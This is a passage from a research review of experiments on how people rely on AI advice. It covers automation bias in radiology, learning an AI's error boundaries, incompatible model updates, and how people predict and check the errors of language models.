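The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right but differed greatly when they were wrong, so a test that used only correct suggestions would have found no benefit from experience. Inexperienced readers departed from about 20% of right suggestions and gave the correct rating after about 20% of wrong ones, which suggests that they could barely tell the two apart. The d′ values are minimum estimates, because a reader may reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating.

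Copying every AI suggestion would have given an accuracy of 70%, and only the very experienced readers did better, by one percentage point. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were also more easily swayed when the AI wrongly suggested a higher, more suspicious category. The average degree of bias in those cases was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

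These percentages compare right suggestions with wrong ones and don't show how well the same readers would have done with no suggestion, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping them. The AI was also simulated and made frequent errors by design, so the results measure how people respond to wrong advice but not how often they receive it in a clinic.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does compare nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. False markings cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the very experienced readers' unchanged result may be partly luck.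 Expertise protected people in both studies, but to different degrees. Some interfaces are designed to protect all readers better by making them decide before they see the advice.

### How simple an error boundary must be

Radiologists can recognise a system's bad suggestion because they know how to read the image. A reviewer without that knowledge can still do well by learning where the system fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) isolated this kind of learning in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* by using a game in which no player had expertise to rely on.

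Online workers labeled a series of objects on an assembly line as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label for each one. A worker who accepted a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong recommendation lost 16 cents. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but paid nothing. The true labels were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

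If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting every recommendation earns nothing on average, because the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents). Computing every answer also earns nothing. A worker whose average trust is perfectly calibrated but who doesn't know the error boundary therefore gains nothing from the AI. Knowing the boundary raises average earnings to 3.2 cents per object.

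Workers did learn simple boundaries. For example, Marvin failed on all small circles for one worker, who after a costly mistake began to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After more losses, and about 45 objects in total, the worker treated all small circles as unsafe and made no more mistakes. This worker's early rule was too narrow, but people can also generalise too far and reject Marvin's advice on all small shapes, which loses good recommendations.

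More complicated boundaries were harder to learn. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two such combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible rules to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected how much workers improved. When Marvin was always right outside the boundary but wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside it, workers still improved with practice, although in the 70% condition fewer than half of them trusted Marvin in many of the rounds where it was right. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and also on 15% of those outside it, workers hardly improved, and the share who chose the better action stayed close to 50%.

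That condition also gave workers less reason to learn the boundary. Outside the boundary, accepting a recommendation was worth an average of 1 cent instead of 4, because the occasional errors were expensive. Some workers may have stopped accepting recommendations because the gain was hardly worth the risk. However, Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless responses, which probably makes the boundaries look easier to learn than they were. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so these thresholds rest on little evidence.

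### When a better system moves its errors

An update can invalidate what a person has learned about a system's error boundary. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now accepts mistakes that the old system did not make.

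In a test with the AI system Marvin, workers labelled 150 objects, and halfway through Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, so the update was compatible with what they had learned. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The compatible update raised scores, but the incompatible one pushed them below those of workers who received no update, because people had to learn again which objects Marvin got wrong.

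A worker who knows the old boundary accepts 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. After a compatible update, a worker with the same habits still earns $3.20, or $3.40 after learning the smaller boundary. In the worst case of an incompatible update, all 15 new errors fall among the 80 objects the worker accepts. The worker then earns only 20 cents, gaining $2.60 from 65 right recommendations and losing $2.40 on 15 wrong ones.

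Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, death in hospital and loan default, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every retrained classifier performed better, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may overstate how incompatible typical updates are. They do show that ordinary training does not protect against incompatibility, because its objective does not distinguish new mistakes from old ones.

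A developer can add such protection by training the new system to minimise

L + λD

where L is the usual measure of error and D is the same measure counted only on examples that the old system got right. A larger λ makes new errors more costly. In the experiments, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger sacrifice. Incompatible updates violate Gans's assumption that a system never gets worse at anything, and give reviewers a further reason to recheck tasks that it used to do well.

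### From narrow aids to language models

The findings about attention should carry over best. Reviewers of AI work often have other things to do, and supervising several agents at once creates competing demands on attention like those under which Parasuraman's participants stopped monitoring the automation. Code review records could show whether programmers get used to good output in the same way. System-wide trust may be stronger with language models, because one model does many different jobs in the same window, while participants in the older experiments could see which display a failure came from.

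Skitka's students could compare an instruction with a perfect gauge, and Marvin's partners could buy the right answer, but a person who reviews a long report may have no such reference. Finding one error also doesn't show whether the rest of the report is sound. This could make overreliance worse than in the laboratory. But a long answer also contains reasoning that a reader can examine, which seems to have helped some ChatBench workers. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that fluent, assured language could increase automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Even experiments with language models may keep the older format. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), for instance, gave trainee radiologists a numerical risk estimate and an explicit interpretation to accept or reject.

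The older aids' faults were also much more stable than a language model's. A language model's success can depend on how a request is worded, so its error boundary can look to a user like the one Marvin's partners failed to learn, with errors on both sides. The model's tasks also vary in far more ways than Marvin's objects, which differed in size, shape and colour.

Better models make fewer mistakes, so people have fewer chances to learn where the remaining ones occur. If Marvin was wrong on a fifth of objects, the worker who mastered small circles after about 45 objects had seen about nine errors. A system that is wrong 2% of the time would make nine errors in about 450 outputs, and the reviewer would have to recognise each one without a score on the screen.

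## Experiments on how people predict where a model will succeed

The workers who learned Marvin's error boundary saw dozens of scored results on objects that differed in only a few ways. Someone who uses a language model has usually seen it write only a few emails or solve a few problems, and has to guess how it would do on a task they haven't tried. Several experiments measure these guesses by showing people some of a model's answers and asking how it would do on other questions.

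### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

Researchers measured how likely people think a language model is to answer a question correctly after they see its answer to a different question. They asked people online for an initial estimate, showed them the model's answer to the other question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

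For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to change people's estimates, and concentrated the survey on those.

They also used BERT to test whether people generalise in a regular way. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted which ones would change people's estimates with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC is the chance that BERT scores a pair that changed people's estimates higher than one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. A formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right reached 0.60. People's generalisations therefore followed a pattern that depended on the content of the questions. BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from a model's wrong answers than from its right ones. On average, BERT put the chance of a changed estimate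 at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

These regular generalisations were often wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got a basic sum wrong. People who saw it keep track of which footballer was playing where expected it to solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

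### Why people may use a more capable model worse

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but users choose which questions to give a model, and their choice depends on what they believe about it. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of use that goes to question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A model that answers more questions correctly can score lower on this measure if it also leads people to give it more questions that it can't answer.

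Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model soon see its limits and ask it only for arithmetic. Users of the stronger model see it solve a hard calculus problem and trust it with all three subjects. If there are 100 questions in each subject, the weaker model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger model gives 200 right and 100 wrong, an accuracy in use of only 67%. The stronger model's users are better off than the weaker model's users if a wrong answer harms them less than a right one helps them, and worse off if it harms them more.

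To see whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. Each pair of questions scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 if not, and b is the predicted belief that it will. The weight α is the importance of doubting a wrong answer relative to trusting a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. The table gives the scores of three of the models, as a share of the highest possible score.

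| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca did best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

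This evidence is weaker than the example with calculus. Nobody in the study chose questions for a model, since the beliefs came from BERT. The gap at the 99% threshold is also small, and each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. This was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. Making fewer mistakes barely improves the score. If one model made half as many errors as another, and people doubted both models' errors equally, the two would score about the same, although users of the first would act on half as many wrong answers. The table therefore suggests that people would be no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's, but it doesn't show that a cautious user would come to more harm with GPT-4.

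### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose an explanation of how people generalise. When we judge another person, we usually assume that they have some level of ability and that tasks range from easy to hard. Solving a hard problem is then strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people judge AI in the same way and rank the tasks by how hard they are for humans. They call this human projection, and write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI as

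λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI)

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1.

One study gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test to adults and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It measured each problem's difficulty for people as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT was right 82% of the time and the adults 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

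The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on these problems and another 222 people to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, expected success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and about 6.5 points for the person. People expected ChatGPT to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

On average, participants expected the model to solve 80% of the problems, almost exactly its real score. But they were about 10 points too optimistic about the easiest problems and 15 points too pessimistic about the hardest. A reviewer with these beliefs would check the hard problems most closely and would catch no more errors than by checking at random.

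The slope for ChatGPT was flatter, but Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope, 3.5 points for every 10, among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans. The flatter slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. They may have thought of it simply as a person who is very good at mathematics.

People also considered how hard a problem is for humans when they learned from ChatGPT's results. The researchers showed each participant ChatGPT's answer to one problem, which was either very easy or very hard for humans, and then asked them again to predict its performance on a different, hard problem. A success raised expectations more if the first problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The estimates imply that a success on a problem 80 points harder raised expectations by about 13 points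 more, while a failure on a problem 68 points easier lowered them by only about 5 points more.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. A typical user knows very little about how a model works, so the most sensible first guess may be that it is more likely to fail at tasks humans find hard. The harm from this guess depends on how closely the model's failures follow human difficulty.

### Sixty rounds of feedback

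Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can persist even after people see many results, because it leads to all-or-nothing decisions. If someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity sees the AI beat humans at one kind of task, they conclude that it must also be better at the other kind. If they see it do worse than humans, they stop using it altogether and learn nothing more about it.

One experiment used two sets of problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. Participants delegated 60 problems one at a time, 30 from each set, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

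The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to humans. After all 60 rounds, 34% of the 59 people in the Morgan group still gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 people in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

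Feedback therefore left many people with the wrong policy. Every participant received feedback, so the experiment can't show how many people it helped. Over the final 20 problems, giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, only 1.2 fewer than the best policy's 14.4. The mistake was also hard to detect. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly between humans and the AI would see the AI do better by luck about one time in six, so some of the people who chose wrongly may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a misleading sample.

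It is less certain that the black-box description helped people choose well. The description also lowered their general expectations of the AI, although the difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for initial beliefs. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the description again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to people misjudging which set was harder for humans, and in the second sample they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". The evidence for better decisions therefore comes from 117 people who saw these labels.

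### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question against a collection of human-checked answers. Its mistakes are therefore sound answers to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food are equally useless. But the baby food answer is much odder, because a person might have misunderstood the question as one about installation.

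Dreyfuss and Raux recruited 905 parents and expectant parents and showed each of them five real conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were helpful, and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw useless answers that were mistakes a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw odd mistakes. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more after the odd mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell by 75% more. Those who saw the odd mistakes were also less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles (39% against 49%). Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, against 3.3% of the other group, but that is only about 6 people against 15, so the choice of link is stronger evidence. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which was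 equally reliable for both.

### An experiment that found no penalty for easy mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. In a preregistered experiment, they showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool at diagrams ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

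Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents if it succeeded. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Ignoring effort and risk aversion, a tool that works 90%, 70% or 50% of the time is worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25 under these rules, so bids might have fallen by $0.20 instead of $0.06. However, participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

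Whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams made little difference to people's bids. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The gap did not grow when people saw more failures. The result does not rule out a modest effect, since the true gap could plausibly be 3 or 4 cents, about as much as two extra failures lowered bids.

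To explain this result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish a jagged frontier's alignment, which is how well it matches what a user expected beforehand, from its clarity, which is how certain the user is about where it lies. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but everyone knows what it can do and relies on it without hesitation. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are right needs fewer examples. But a user can also reach clarity through experience, or because a tool's failures follow an obvious pattern.

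In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones were equally easy to notice, so Anthis and colleagues think that clarity was similar in both groups and that alignment alone mattered little. They did not vary clarity, so this is a hypothesis. They propose to test it by linking the tool's failures to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by making the failures random. The workers who played with Marvin hardly improved when its errors fell on both sides of the boundary, which is some reason to think that clarity matters.

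### Why the two sets of results differ

Both teams studied failures on easy tasks, but the mathematics experiment on updating showed each participant only one result. In the diagram experiment, participants who saw the tool fail on the five simplest diagrams also saw it succeed on the five most complex. Someone who judges the tool as they would a person should find the failures surprisingly bad and the successes surprisingly good, and the two surprises may cancel out.

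In the simplest model that psychologists use to score tests, the Rasch model, they cancel exactly. The chance that someone of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

If everyone attempts the same ten tasks, the number they get right contains all the available information about their ability. Participants who projected human difficulty onto the tool in this way would have reached the same estimate of its ability in both groups, so the null result does not count against projection. In the parenting experiment, differences in the successes could not offset differences in the mistakes, because both groups saw the same three good answers and only the mistakes differed.

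Anthis and colleagues' measure of reliance could also hide an effect. Their main comparison averages each participant's bids over diagrams of every difficulty. Participants who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. The comparison therefore tests whether mistakes on simple diagrams lower people's overall trust, but not whether people learned where the tool fails.

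Another possible explanation, though at most a partial one, is that mistakes on easy tasks change what people believe without changing what they do. Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the task how useful they found AI in general, and these ratings fell more after failures on simple diagrams (p = 0.036). But the parents who saw Dewey's odd mistakes changed both their beliefs and their behaviour.

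The tasks also differed. Over 90% of adults could solve the easy mathematics problems and most could not solve the hard ones, whereas a person could draw any of the diagrams with some effort. A failure on a three-box diagram may have seemed less shocking than a failure on an easy mathematics problem.

People may also have become used to uneven AI between 2023 and 2026. Anthis and colleagues divided participants by how often they read or watched material about AI. Those who rarely or never did so bid significantly less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, but the others did not. This exploratory subgroup analysis needs repeating, but it suggests that projection is strongest in people who know least about AI.

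### How well human difficulty predicts a model's failures

Projection would do no harm if models failed where people do. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and the editing of text and data. The tasks varied widely in difficulty, with addition ranging from one-digit to 100-digit numbers and science from basic to graduate-level questions. For almost every model and type of task, accuracy fell clearly as the tasks became harder for people. The mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux chose were an extreme case, in that ChatGPT showed no such trend on them. This may be because school mathematics covers only part of the range of difficulty that Zhou and colleagues tested.

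But users still had to check answers at almost every level of difficulty, because the models solved some very hard problems and failed some very easy ones. The exception was GPT-4's science answers, which were nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, with no clear progress on easy ones. Newer models also declined to answer much less often than early ones, and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

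Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. They hoped to find a safe region, where the models made few errors on easy tasks and people caught the errors they did make. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are both easy to check. On harder tasks, people knew the question was difficult but did not reject more of the answers. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, people's expectations of ChatGPT fell steadily as the questions got harder. Evidently people can expect a model to struggle with a question and still accept its answer once they see it.

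The newest of those 32 models dates from 2023, and none of them used the extended reasoning that later models do before answering. In some studies of reasoning models, a problem's difficulty for people still predicts its difficulty for models fairly well. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation and found a correlation of 0.67 between their success rates. People were right only 49% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, but 85% of the time on those that at least three quarters solved. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found weaker correlations, of 0.30 to 0.47, between people and small reasoning models trying to understand deliberately confusing computer code, and almost none for models without reasoning training.

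People's ratings of a task can also help predict whether a model will succeed at it. *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, found that their accuracy followed human ratings of how difficult and how feasible each prediction was more closely than it followed the models' own ratings.

The success of stronger models seems less closely related to how hard people find a problem. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. Students' national error rates on these problems explained 27% of the variation across problems in the models' average accuracy when the models answered at once, and 18% when they reasoned first. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found a similar change within a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple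 statistical tool to predict the model's success from its internal activity. The correlation between these predictions and how hard students had found the same problems fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer.

A relationship of this strength makes human difficulty a reasonable first guide to what to check, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The guide can also mislead users who switch models. Park and colleagues show that models with similar scores can have quite different patterns of failure. Some fail mostly where students fail, while others fail on problems that students find easy. For some models, reasoning even introduced mistakes. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 11 of the 204 easier problems correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it.

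The best models now make few mistakes on such exams. Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, solved 99.4% of the 339 Korean problems, missing about two. A user who saw neither error might reasonably conclude that the model could be trusted with anything easier.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind changed well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Reasoning models of the time were excellent at the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, often because they reproduced parts of the memorised solution. By human standards, someone who had just watched a model solve the original would have had good reason to expect it to solve the easy version too, and to leave that answer unchecked.

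## Experiments on how people judge a model's wrong answers

Someone reviewing a model's answer can look for mistakes in it, while someone predicting whether the model will succeed has only the question. But reviewers may still accept a wrong answer because it is plausible, as the experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggested. Several recent experiments have shown people wrong answers and measured how often they notice the errors.

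### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model got them wrong almost every time.

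When people were not paid for accuracy, those without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with AI declined 1% to 6%. People with AI also gave fewer correct answers (9.2% against 27.5%). Because access to the AI was random, both groups should have known about equally many answers. The advice therefore led people to miss about two thirds or more of the questions they would have got right alone. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

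Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing, so answering made sense only for someone more than 50% sure. The table shows results from the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
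|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI about fewer questions (4.5 of the six instead of 5.3), gave more right answers and declined a little more often. They still lost an average of about 6 cents per question, though they could have lost nothing by declining every question. Payment barely changed the confidence of people with AI, which was still nearly double that of people without it (73.5 against 37.7). In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically and payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have overridden advice they had already seen.

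These gains don't show that payment made people better at recognising wrong advice. When nearly all the advice is wrong, anyone who relies on it less will do better, including someone who has simply become more suspicious.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such unreliable advice can't have been sensible delegation, but that depends on what people could know at the time. The researchers found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, so people used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right, though stopping would often be good in that case.

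### Planted errors in medical advice

Doctors have more knowledge to check advice against than people guessing at film details. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The recommendations for one group were error-free. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

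The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of the physicians who were right in those cases may not have looked at the advice.

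The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. It had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without this flawed assistant.

### How often the advice is wrong

An assistant that is wrong in half or nearly all cases is much worse than most that people choose to use. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the errors a model naturally made. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them, and could revise their own.

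Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.7, which is better than the 0.4 in the ten pooled datasets described earlier but still modest.

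The published counts also imply that CORA was wrong in 92 cases, or 12.5%, so the physicians would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had copied its every answer. They failed to adopt right advice in 61 cases and gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17, so they lost more right answers by ignoring CORA than by believing it. However, the questions came from public test sets that the model may have seen in training, so its accuracy on real patients could be lower.

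The same behaviour would have looked much worse in an experiment with more planted errors. Suppose that people always switch at the rates these physicians did, and that the AI errs equally often on the questions they know and the ones they don't. If a share e of the advice is wrong, their accuracy changes by

0.188(1 − e) − 0.251e

The first term is the gain from right advice and the second is the loss from wrong advice.

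| Share of advice that is wrong | Where that share occurred | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | CORA's own errors | +13 |
| 30% | Mammography experiment | +6 |
| 50% | Trial with flawed ChatGPT advice | −3 |
| 100% | Film questions (approximately) | −25 |

Advice would start to do net harm once about 43% of it was wrong. These figures illustrate the effect of the error rate alone and do not predict the results of the other experiments, which differed in other ways too. For example, CORA's users had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

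A system that errs less often than CORA has fewer chances to do harm through wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of an image-reading system whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

Planted errors could also make people look better at catching mistakes than they are. Someone who has just seen several bad recommendations may become wary, while a system that is wrong 2% of the time gives people little reason to be suspicious. Natural errors may also fall where people are least able to spot them. CORA was wrong on 20% of the questions that the physicians had got wrong alone and on 9% of those they had got right. Nearly half of its errors were on questions the physicians had got wrong alone, so those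 errors could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one, but the physicians were also least equipped to correct them.

The physicians seem to have relied largely on CORA's citations when deciding whether to believe it. When they thought at least one source supported the answer, they adopted 77% of the right advice and resisted only 35% of the wrong advice. When they saw no support, they adopted 34% of the right advice and resisted 92% of the wrong advice. The figures for wrong advice come from only 23 and 25 cases.

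It was reasonable for physicians to rely on citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But in cases where advice could help or harm, physicians also saw support for about half of the wrong answers, and when they did, they usually deferred to CORA. The study can't establish that the citations caused this deference, because physicians who already found an answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it.

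### When people reject right advice

CORA's users made too little use of good advice, and the ChatBench workers also seemed to give the AI's information much less weight than it deserved. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar pattern in a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good suggestions, or they may never have asked the questions that would have produced them.

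*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' performance, one on managing patients' care and one on diagnosis. In neither trial did physicians with AI clearly outperform the AI alone.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

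Vaccaro and colleagues mention both overreliance and underreliance as possible reasons for such losses. But accepting a wrong answer can't make a team less accurate than its AI, because the AI alone would have made the same mistake. Where each case calls for a single answer, a team does worse than its AI only if people overrule right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. The losses in experiments where the AI outperformed people are therefore signs of misplaced distrust, even if the same people also accepted many errors.

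Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show how much depends on people's own ability. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People came close to that limit with the birds, but with the reviews they would have scored higher by copying the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. They did not test this directly, and the two tasks differ in other ways besides how well people do them.

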